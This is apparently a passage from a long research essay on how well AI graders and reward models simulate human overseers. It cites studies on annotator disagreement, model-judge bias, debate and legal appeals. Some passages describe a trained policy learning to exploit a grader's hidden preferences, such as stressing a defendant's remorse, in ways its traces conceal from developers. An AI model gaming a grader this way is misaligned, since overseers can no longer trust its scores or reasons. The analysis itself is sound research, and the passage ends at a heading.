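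When a written policy gives considerations to weigh instead of a rule to apply, the grader must predict how the policy's authors would weigh them in the case at hand. It is then simulating the authors, with the text as its main evidence about them. It could instead substitute its own opinion and cite whichever passage fits, and its reasoning trace might look much the same.

Training then magnifies the grader's preferences. Suppose the grader favors the rewrite in 60% of its traces and the refusal in 40%, so that a rewrite earns 0.6 on average and a refusal 0.4. The model being trained increases its reward by choosing the rewrite more often, however small the difference. With enough training it will rewrite nearly every time, even on a question that might have divided the written policy's authors.

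Sometimes the policy contains no relevant passage. Another user, who was homeschooling, asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. O3 approved because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude objected that deliberately omitting established theories made it inaccurate. The Model Spec requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether an omission can violate that requirement.

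### Making the text more precise

An obvious remedy is to write more rules and examples. He et al. borrowed two methods from law, which has long had to deal with ambiguous statutes. They revised rules that graders disagreed on, much as agencies write detailed regulations to implement a vague law. They also told graders how to interpret the rules, as legal canons do for judges. Both methods made a panel of model judges significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations.

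Consistent grading is useful because a model learns little from a noisy reward. But judges can agree on a reading of the policy that its writers would reject. *SpecEval* (2025) found that the precise wording of a rule could lead judges to fail answers that followed its spirit. More exact wording could make this worse by leading every judge to apply the same badly chosen phrase in the same way.

Examples have a similar problem, because an author who picks one good example over another may be deciding many later cases without knowing it. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models read requirements from the European Union's AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, and decide which ones an automated checker could verify. Rewording the instructions made no difference to how often the models disagreed. Adding a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and worked examples reduced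 the share of contested requirements by 30.9 percentage points for the AI Act and 19.6 for FINRA. The study then replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct. More than a third of the requirements settled with either set of examples were settled with only one of them. Accuracy was 57.7% with the first set and 75.9% with the second, while always answering "yes" would have scored 74.6%.

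### When the authors would change their minds

A more serious objection is that people often discover what they think only when they see a new case. OpenAI's rules on wrongdoing changed in this way. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier version that required a model to refuse any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for a crime. The revised version depends on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, so a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. A grader that faithfully applied the earlier version would have penalized answers that OpenAI later preferred.

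Yuan and colleagues explain that blanket refusal suited the early models, which couldn't handle fine distinctions, but became unnecessarily restrictive as models grew more capable. A better judge could have anticipated the change only by recognizing that the old rules were partly a response to the early models' limits and that those limits no longer applied. Neither fact need appear in the text of the rules.

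Much of what experts know never gets written down. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* gave the example of industrial equipment with a stated pressure limit. Engineers build in a safety margin, and experienced operators know they can exceed the limit in an emergency, but they pass this on by word of mouth. An AI with only the manual would have no way to learn it. Mowshowitz distinguishes getting a model to follow a fixed set of rules from choosing rules that one would want it to follow. He argues that deliberative alignment helps with the first, and that if the rules are wrong, it makes the model better at doing the wrong thing.

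OpenAI's researchers expected their rules to change. In the paper's discussion, which *LLMs之o3* reprints, they argue that learning to make a model follow today's rules precisely is good preparation for making it follow better ones later. There is also a case for having a judge stick to an outdated text. If the judge updates the rules by guessing what their writers would now want, nobody can tell whether the guess is sound, whereas people can debate an explicit revision. This argument seems right for serious risks, where predictability matters most, but it is less persuasive for the testimony, because the existing text doesn't determine an answer and the judge has to guess anyway.

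A judge could instead refer such cases to the policy's authors. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreement between graders to find passages that need work. From their figures, all three graders must have agreed on about 58% of the 5,000 answers, leaving some 2,100 for people to decide. At the rubric pace in *JudgmentBench*, that would take about 165 hours, which is feasible for a company. The decisions could go into the next version of the policy, and developers could leave the contested prompts out of training in the meantime. This would not catch cases where the graders agree but the policy's authors would disagree with all of them, as with the old rule on wrongdoing.

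Authors could also keep a better record of how they reached their conclusions. Courts interpreting a statute can consult committee reports and debates, but He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI produces nothing comparable. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* summarizes a proposal by Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, in which a jury of ordinary people would debate difficult questions, consult experts and vote. A model would train on the transcripts as well as the verdicts, then simulate a similar debate when it faced a new question. The transcripts would give it evidence of how people weigh one consideration against another and what changes their minds, which a list of rules mostly leaves out.

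## Whether more reasoning brings a grader closer to people

An overseer can be a group whose members may still disagree however long they think. A grader that simulated such a group would have to predict the disagreement as well as the majority verdict. Most tests of graders can't show whether a grader predicts disagreement, because researchers first combine several people's labels into one. When reasoning raises a grader's accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench, the grader is matching that single label more often.

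### Predicting a three-to-two split

Suppose five annotators read a social media post and three of them call it hate speech. The share who say yes, p, is 0.6. The usual measure of how much people disagree is the variance

variance = p(1 − p)

which is 0.24 here, close to the maximum of 0.25 for an even split. If a model predicts that a share q will say yes, its predicted variance is q(1 − q) and its distance from the annotators is |p − q|.

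| Predicted share saying yes | Predicted variance | Distance from the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If three of five annotators say yes to a post, a predicted yes share of 0.4 matches their level of disagreement exactly, even though it gets the majority wrong. A prediction of 1.0 gets the majority right but misses both dissenters. Researchers therefore use two measures over many posts. The correlation between the annotators' variances and the model's shows how well the model identifies contentious posts, and the average distance between the predicted and actual shares shows how well it predicts the split.

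In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues applied both measures to three tasks: detecting hate speech, recognizing emotions in online comments, and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. They split the emotion task into positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, for a total of five datasets. The labels for the chatbot answers came from HelpSteer2, which also supplied some of RM-R1's training data.

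The researchers tested 60 setups, which were all the combinations of

- three kinds of reasoning: ordinary models that answered immediately, ordinary models prompted to reason first, and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family
- prompts with and without five worked examples
- two ways of getting a prediction: asking the model what share of annotators would say yes, or asking ten times for the likeliest label and counting the answers
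- five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The four smaller reasoning models had learned from R1's outputs by distillation.

Each dataset had a random sample of 1,000 items and a contested set of 200. On every contested item, at least two annotators dissented, and the minority made up between a third and a half of the group.

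In 98% of comparisons on contested items, asking the model directly what share of annotators chose a label gave an estimate closer to the real share than counting ten of the model's own answers. So when a grader averages its verdicts over several reasoning traces, the share of traces that favor an answer may be a poor guide to the share of people who would. The comparison is somewhat biased against counting, because the prompts used for counting asked for the majority's label, which encouraged the model to give the same answer every time.

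With direct predictions, the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on contested items. Ni and colleagues then made the reasoning models think longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait". One replacement beat letting the model stop naturally in 60% of comparisons, and two did so in 57.5%, but neither result was statistically significant. Prompting ordinary models to reason did help, beating immediate answers in 70% of comparisons.

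The average distances for contested items, taken over the five datasets and all model sizes, are less striking than the 18% figure.

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary model, prompted to reason | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Without examples, the reasoning models came slightly closer to people than ordinary models that answered immediately, but not as close as ordinary models that reasoned when prompted. So the results count against one way of training models to reason, not against reasoning in general. None of the averages is good. The minority share on these items is at least a third, so always guessing 50% would never be off by more than 0.167.

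Ni and colleagues read 40 cases on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's responses focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. R1 typically predicted that no annotator would see hate speech in posts without slurs or profanity, such as one that mocked "the left" for panicking over a Supreme Court retirement. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer may have taught R1 to look for a single correct reading of the guidelines.

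### Newer models and repeated answers

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, and later tests measure somewhat different things. The closest is *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model, predict how annotators' labels would divide on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical implication, and sampled ten predictions for each item. Averaging the ten reduced the distance from the annotators on all four datasets, typically by about a tenth. They also had a second model grade every step of the reasoning and kept the prediction with the best-graded reasoning, but this was almost no better than a single sample.

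Always choosing the closest of the ten predictions would have cut the distance on sarcasm from 1.00 to 0.51, but the predictions with the best-looking reasoning were not the closest. Checking each step is an effective way to find the right answer in mathematics, but a forecast of other people's reactions can be wrong about how many would laugh even when no step in it is false. Ruiz and colleagues did not test the model without reasoning, so their study doesn't show whether newer training has removed the weakness that Ni and colleagues found.

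Sampling a model repeatedly also shows how much its own view varies. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, asked ten ordinary models for their opinions on 20 topics, including free speech, immigration and surrogacy. Each model answered every question five times, on a scale the researchers coded from −1 to 1. Their reliability score is

reliability = 1 − (average difference between pairs of answers) / 2

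If a model answers "agree" (0.5) four times and "neutral" (0) once, four of the ten pairs differ by 0.5. The average difference is 0.2, so the reliability is 0.9.

Prompting the models to reason lowered reliability in nine of the ten models. Most drops were small, such as from 0.92 to 0.90 for GPT-4o. Asking the models to reflect on their reasoning and reconsider usually lowered reliability further, and the smallest Llama model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Kour and colleagues suggest that different lines of reasoning lead to different answers, or that reasoning brings out conflicts that don't appear in an immediate answer.

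This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, in their work on judgment distributions, that reasoning narrows a judge's spread of scores, because they measured the spread within a single trace and Kour and colleagues compared separate traces. The narrowing often reduced accuracy. When judges scored answers and the researchers took the mean score, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

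Neither kind of spread has to resemble the spread among people. A model's verdicts might be split between two views that hardly anyone holds, or split 50–50 on a question that divides people 90–10. Kour and colleagues measured only the models' own stated opinions, so their result shows that reasoning can make a verdict less stable, but not whether reasoning brings the verdict closer to people's.

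### More effort and fewer impossible tasks

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied judges' reasoning effort and compared them with people who had worked slowly. The researchers collected recordings of AI agents carrying out 305 long computer tasks, some of which involved moving material between several applications. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. An annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and a reviewer labeled the task independently before the two compared notes. These labels are far closer to slow judgments than the usual quick preferences are.

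The researchers then gave the same job to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight, measures agreement with the human labels on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the judge decides | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 94.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 67.5 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
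| Whether the step makes progress | 69.5 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 67.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Average | 74.8 | 82.0 | 95.4 |

Reasoning brought the judge much closer to people on completion but moved it further from them on feasibility. People marked subgoals infeasible 15.3% of the time. The judge did so 9.7% of the time without reasoning and only 5.1% with maximum reasoning. With maximum reasoning, the mid-sized model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also did worse on feasibility, while the smallest model scored the same as it did without reasoning.

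Wang and colleagues point out that feasibility can be hard to judge. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and a judge that reasons longer may think of more places the option could be. But the human annotators agreed closely on feasibility, so legitimate differences of opinion can't explain much of the gap. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that maximum reasoning effort was best. A policy trained on that judge might then lose reward for correctly reporting that something can't be done.

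### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Model judges often share mistakes, so a judge's score can contain a component that all the models have in common and people don't:

judge's score = people's shared view + the models' shared tilt + the judge's own error

Averaging many judges removes only the last part. Agreement among the judges rises with both shared parts, so it can't show how large the tilt is.

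*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found that models grading legal analyses agreed with each other far more than with people. GPT-5.4 analyzed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models set to high reasoning effort then rated how thoroughly each analysis covered the steps of the court's legal test. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

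The contrast is less stark than it looks. The students nearly always gave high ratings and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but such agreement adds little to the chance-corrected measure. Their average was also noisy. If the correlation between two students is roughly 0.09, even a judge that perfectly captured their shared view would correlate with the average of three at only about 0.48. On conciseness, the models agreed with each other no more than the students did (0.08 for the models, 0.11 for the students). The models and the students also ranked the three prompts that the researchers had given GPT-5.4 in the same order.

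*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Microsoft Research, avoids some of these problems. It used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five models. The study correlated raters only in pairs, so none had the advantage of being compared with an average.

| What raters judged | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person |
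|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the two more subjective criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the models' agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level between people. On the checkable requirements, the models' agreement with people reached 88% of that level. Similarly, in the reward-model benchmarks, reasoning graders gained most on problems with a checkable answer.

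The choice of target can make models look like better judges than humans. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared each model with the average of the three people, its correlation on the checkable requirements would have been 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two people.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that this mistake had affected research on judging software. (This is a different He from the one who worked on statutory interpretation.) In earlier studies, model judges seemed to beat people on the items that people disputed most. This was partly because the judge had to match a pooled label, while people had to match each other. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them also makes those raters look unreliable on those items, so a rater whose labels weren't used in the selection will tend to look better. When He and colleagues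 put a held-out person in the judge's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage on contested summaries of computer code.

With a fair baseline, the best judges from the original studies scored below people overall on all three benchmarks. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several AI agents. None was consistently better than the older judges, so stronger models alone have evidently not closed the gap.

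Pooling several judges does not close the gap either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combinations of judges converged on the models' shared view. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight untrained judges was less accurate than one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Two researchers and two models compared AI-written research proposals, and the researchers and models preferred opposite proposals in only 7% to 10% of comparisons, about as often as the two models disagreed with each other. This measure is generous because it never counts a tie as a conflict, and the researchers judged only ten topics. But they chose topics they knew well, and experts may look for much the same things in a proposal as the models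 do.

### Agreeing on the details and weighing them differently

Models could share a bias because they pick up on different attributes of an answer than people do, or because they weigh those attributes differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. It had 21 models choose the better answer in about 50,000 pairs and, separately, say which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

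When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. Judges who chose different winners did differ in some of what they noticed, though. They agreed only 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate.

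Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge:

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here d is 1 if A has more of an attribute and −1 if it has less, w is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. For the teacher's two essays, suppose A is more fluent and less accurate, b is zero, and two judges both notice the bad statistic. The first judge has a weight of 1 on fluency and 0.5 on accuracy, so the total is 0.5 and the probability of choosing A is 0.62. The second has weights of 0.5 and 1.5, so the total is −1 and the probability is 0.27.

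Each judge's estimated weights were stable across different halves of the data but differed considerably between judges. People showed a similar pattern. On 21 cases where the models had disagreed, seven human raters agreed with each other on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons.

If differences of this kind explain much of the gap between a grader and its overseer, more reasoning won't necessarily help, because it gives the grader no information about how much this overseer minds a bad statistic. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' attribute comparisons fixed and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels. Agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on average, and all 21 judges improved. Some of the labels came from AI models or benchmark rules, so the gain doesn't purely reflect closer agreement with people. The researchers also tried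 fine-tuning four of the judges. Reweighting did better than fine-tuning with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning on all the labels did better for three of the four.

### Less noise or fewer views

Two opposing interpretations of what a reasoning judge does lead to different predictions. One is that people label quickly, get tired and contradict themselves, and the judge's reasoning removes this noise and recovers what they would agree on if they judged more carefully. The other is that people differ because they care about different things, and the judge replaces their range of views with one view typical of models.

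| | Reasoning removes noise | Reasoning substitutes a model's view |
|---|---|---|
| The judge compared with one member of a group | Matches the rest of the group better | Matches it worse on questions of taste |
| Pooling several models | Helps, because their errors cancel out | Helps little, because they share a tilt |
| Which items divide people | Mostly unpredictable | Partly predictable from the text and the people |
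| The same people with more time | Converge on the judge's verdict | Stay divided, or converge on something else |

Some results support the noise reading. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts correlated with each other at only 0.158 on average, while a model judge correlated with the experts' average at 0.715. Comparing these two figures overstates the judge's advantage, for the reason Mukherjee and colleagues give, but the experts' figures imply that even a typical expert's correlation with the average of the other 15 would be only about 0.34. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge comparing pairs of arguments agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. On average 65% of the annotators were in that majority, so the judge matched it somewhat more often than a typical annotator did.

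Evidence from fiction points the other way. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories, one by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model. The reasoning models received 55.2% of the readers' votes, but a panel of model judges, which the researchers had tuned to match earlier human ratings, preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs. Removing noise from the readers' judgments could make a narrow majority decisive, but it couldn't reverse that majority, as the judges did in some pairs comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The judges preferred R1's story in 19 of those 20 pairs, while R1 received only 42.9% of the readers' votes. If most readers had preferred R1 in all 19, it would have received at least 54%.

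In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), however, models were less certain about questions of legal philosophy on which human annotators agreed less. A model's uncertainty may therefore help identify questions that divide people, even if its final verdict gives only one side.

Which reading fits better may depend on the task. Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on a few thousand items that several people had labeled. On hate speech, the better model predicted the amount of disagreement fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55, which means that much of the disagreement must be systematic. On preferences between chatbot answers, its correlation was 0.02. This could mean that such preferences are mostly noise, or that people disagree for reasons that depend on the annotators and are hard to detect from the text. The low correlation could also reflect a smaller training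 set.

If the target is a considered verdict, quick labels can't decide between the two readings. Suppose five teachers glance at the two essays and three prefer the fluent one, while a judge that reasons carefully predicts that none would prefer it. The judge's prediction is 0.6 away from the quick labels. If all five would prefer the other essay after an afternoon of checking, the judge was exactly right. If they would still divide three to two, because some forgive a bad citation in a well-written essay, the judge was wrong by 0.6. We can't tell which is true from the quick labels, because they are the same in both cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people reversed many of their own slight preferences within three days, so some of the division in quick labels is surely noise, but we don't know how much would remain after real deliberation.

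Agreement among quick labels can mislead too. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), a study of how people decide whether one sentence follows from another, found that labels don't always show how annotators reached them. Five teachers who all prefer the fluent essay at first glance may do so for different reasons, only some of which would still hold after they checked the source.

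## People and models judging the same arguments and the same legal appeal

Testing whether a model changes its answers where people do requires asking both a question, showing them new arguments, and asking again. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models. The questions were factual, so the results also show whether the changed answers were more accurate.

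### Correct and mistaken starting beliefs

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Which statement in a pair seems more plausible depends on a more general belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft tends to accept the false statement that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger travel in the 1970s. Someone who has heard of Concorde more readily accepts the true statement that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market.

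Participants first chose between two general statements, which sorted them into people with a correct starting belief and people with a mistaken one. Where one group was too large, the researchers dropped some of its responses at random. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and then they answered the specific question again. In a comparison condition, a single copy of Opus argued for one statement, true or false, and took questions from the participant.

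The models could not be sorted in this way because they already knew most of the facts. Without any special prompt, they chose the true statement about 80% of the time before the debate. Carro and colleagues therefore also ran them with standing instructions that assigned a correct or mistaken general belief. The model's first specific answer matched its assigned belief 87% of the time, while people's first answers matched their own general beliefs 67% of the time.

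### Corrected answers and abandoned ones

Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who read a single advocate instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than the debate group's rise from 58 to 68. The samples are too small to distinguish the two groups' final accuracies, but the difference between their changes in accuracy, 18.8 percentage points, is about twice its standard error.

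The model judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, a statistically significant increase. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not significant. GPT-4o and two Gemini models also showed no significant change.

These figures are hard to compare because people and models started from such different places. If a judge has accuracy a before the debate, its accuracy afterward is

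a(1 − l) + (1 − a)c

where l is the share of right answers it abandons and c is the share of wrong answers it corrects. Both shares follow from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| People, single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
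| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

A single advocate talked people out of right answers about as often as wrong ones, whereas a debate mostly talked them out of wrong ones. Claude abandoned right answers at about the same rate as people did, but it started with many more of them. If each had kept its own rates of abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, people starting at Claude's 85.3% accuracy would have fallen to about 81%, and Claude starting at people's 41.3% would have risen to about 47%. The rates might not stay the same, since people who know a subject may be harder to persuade. Still, people's gain and Claude's loss don't show that they respond to argument in opposite ways. The clearer difference is that people corrected a larger share of their mistakes, though Claude's share is based on only 28 wrong answers.

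Planting beliefs gives models more mistakes to correct but makes the results harder to interpret. After the debate, people with a mistaken starting belief corrected 36% of their wrong answers. The five proprietary models with a planted mistaken belief corrected between 4% (GPT-5.2) and 26% (GPT-4o). Claude corrected 8% and abandoned 23 of the 26 right answers it had given. But the instructions told the models to answer authentically from the assigned point of view and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find these instructions in conflict, so a model that kept its planted belief may have been following the first one.

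A cleaner test would use facts that emerged after the models were trained, so that the models started with no more information than the people. Earlier experiments came close to this by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate did help the model judges in those experiments.

Small open-weight models tended to favor whichever side they read first. Without a planted belief, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma was right 68% of the time when it read the true side first and 27% when it read it second. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order, though the researchers tested it with planted beliefs.

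Carro and colleagues used only model judges that were weaker than the debaters, to imitate an overseer supervising a more capable system. The results may not carry over to a grader that is as capable as the policy it scores. The paper reports how often judges changed their minds and in which direction, but not whether people and models changed their minds on the same questions. A simulation of a particular overseer would have to predict which questions that overseer would change their mind on.

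### One person in a room with two models

In another condition, about a hundred people each joined a text chat with two model judges after reading the debate. The researchers had planted a correct belief in one model and a mistaken belief in the other, and each model argued for its side in turns of up to 50 words. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of partners they had. Everyone answered the specific question three times.

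| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, correct starting belief | 64.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| People, mistaken starting belief | 33.3% | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| Models, correct planted belief | 83.7% | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Models, mistaken planted belief | 22.1% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

People improved slightly at each step, though none of their gains was statistically significant. The models gained more from the debate but lost most of that gain in the discussion. The two models in a room gave the same answer in only about a third of rooms, both before and after the discussion.

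People's average confidence rose from 63 to 76 over the three answers. It rose from 61 to 73 even among those who had started with a mistaken belief, most of whom were still wrong at the end. In rooms containing only people, the discussion raised confidence from 66 to 71, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. The models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, including for models that were wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

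People were still more often right when they were more confident. Of the answers they gave after reading a debate but before discussing it, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with confidence of at least 75. In the panels of models, confidence depended mainly on the planted belief. Models were 10 points more confident in answers that fitted the belief, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers. A developer who gave more weight to a grader's confident verdicts could therefore be giving more weight to what the grader already believed.

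### One appeal, two defendants and two precedents

Carro and colleagues could check every answer against a true statement. Legal appeals have no such answer key, although the law limits what a judge may consider. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that people had already decided in two earlier experiments. Spamann and Klöhn had given it to 31 US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) and to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024).

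The appeal comes from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court has convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting war crimes because he supplied an army that committed them. He argues that the prosecution also had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he aimed his support at the crimes themselves.

The experiment varied the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character has no bearing on the legal question. The precedent was a real decision by the tribunal's appeals chamber, either one holding that specific direction is unnecessary, which favors upholding the conviction, or one holding that it is required, which favors reversing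 it. The precedent did not bind the judges, but they could properly rely on it.

Each judge decided one of the four versions within an hour, with access to the agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the statute, the precedent and the trial judgment. GPT-4o received the same material, but the precedent and the trial judgment were too long for it to read together with everything else, so it worked from its own summaries of them. It decided each version 25 times. Those 100 decisions measure how consistent one model is, so they are not comparable to a sample of 100 judges.

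The differences that Posner and Saran report imply the following shares of decisions upholding the conviction.

| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent favors upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent favors upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent favors reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
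| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent favors reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The precedent affected the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, while the defendant's character made little difference to either. The judges, by contrast, upheld 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the other defendant's, and the precedent had no detectable effect on them in the direction it pointed. Spamann and Klöhn also surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

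The evidence that sympathy moved the judges is weaker than it looks from the overall figures. Nearly all of it comes from the two versions in which the precedent favored upholding the conviction, where the percentages are based on 4 of 10 judges for one defendant and 7 of 7 for the other. When the precedent favored reversing, the judges treated the two men almost alike. They also upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when the precedent favored reversing it, which neither sympathy nor respect for precedent explains.

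Later experiments support the weak effect of law more clearly than the effect of sympathy. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) had 299 judges from seven countries decide an international criminal appeal and could barely detect an effect of precedent. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law mattered and no evidence that sympathy did. Posner and Saran gave the accident case to models, which mostly followed the law.

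The choice of human group matters as much as the choice of model. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed experiments and concluded that lay people usually behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. If a developer collected labels from law students because judges were too expensive, the resulting grader might agree closely with those labels but poorly with the judges it was supposed to represent.

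### What the written reasons left out

All three groups explained their decisions in a short paragraph. Posner and Saran counted how many mentioned precedent, the tribunal's statute, or policy (the ruling's effect on future conduct).

| Group | Precedent | Statute | Policy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 61% | 34% | 16% | 93 words |
| Students | 63% | 46% | 63% | 163 words |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 76% | 0% | 145 words |

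GPT-4o's verdicts were closest to the students', but the students often appealed to policy and GPT-4o never did. The judges cited precedent in most of their explanations, even though precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. None of the groups mentioned sympathy.

A judge who felt sympathy would have good reason not to write about it. *Heart Versus Head* (2015), a study of whether judges follow the law or their feelings, points out that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties. A written opinion is also meant to show the parties and other courts that the ruling has a legal basis, not to record how the judge reached it.

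The judges may also have been unaware of any influence. Each saw only one defendant, so none could compare their decision with the one they would have made about the other man. Every judge's explanation could be sincere, and researchers would still see the effect when they compared the groups. Posner and Saran mention another possibility, that a judge might take remorse as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent, but no judge wrote this.

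This gap is a problem for training a grader on an overseer's reasons, as Ye and Benton did with critiques from Claude Opus. Suppose a grader learns to reason as the judges do in their opinions, by weighing the precedent, the statute and the briefs. If it applied those reasons as GPT-4o did, it would uphold the sympathetic man's conviction whenever the precedent favored it. It could match the judges' stated reasons closely and still reach the wrong verdict in six of the ten cases where they ruled on that version.

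If the grader also trained on the verdicts, it might learn that remorseful defendants tend to win. Its reasoning traces would probably still discuss precedent, as the judges' opinions do. A policy trained to draft appeals that this grader scores could then learn to emphasize its client's remorse, and a developer reading the grader's traces would not see why those drafts scored so well. Posner and Saran decided against fine-tuning partly for this reason. They expected that a model would not learn to consider sympathy from published opinions, and that if fine-tuning did bring its decisions closer to the judges', the cause would more likely be a statistical association between the type of case and the outcome.

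### Asking the model to predict or imitate judges

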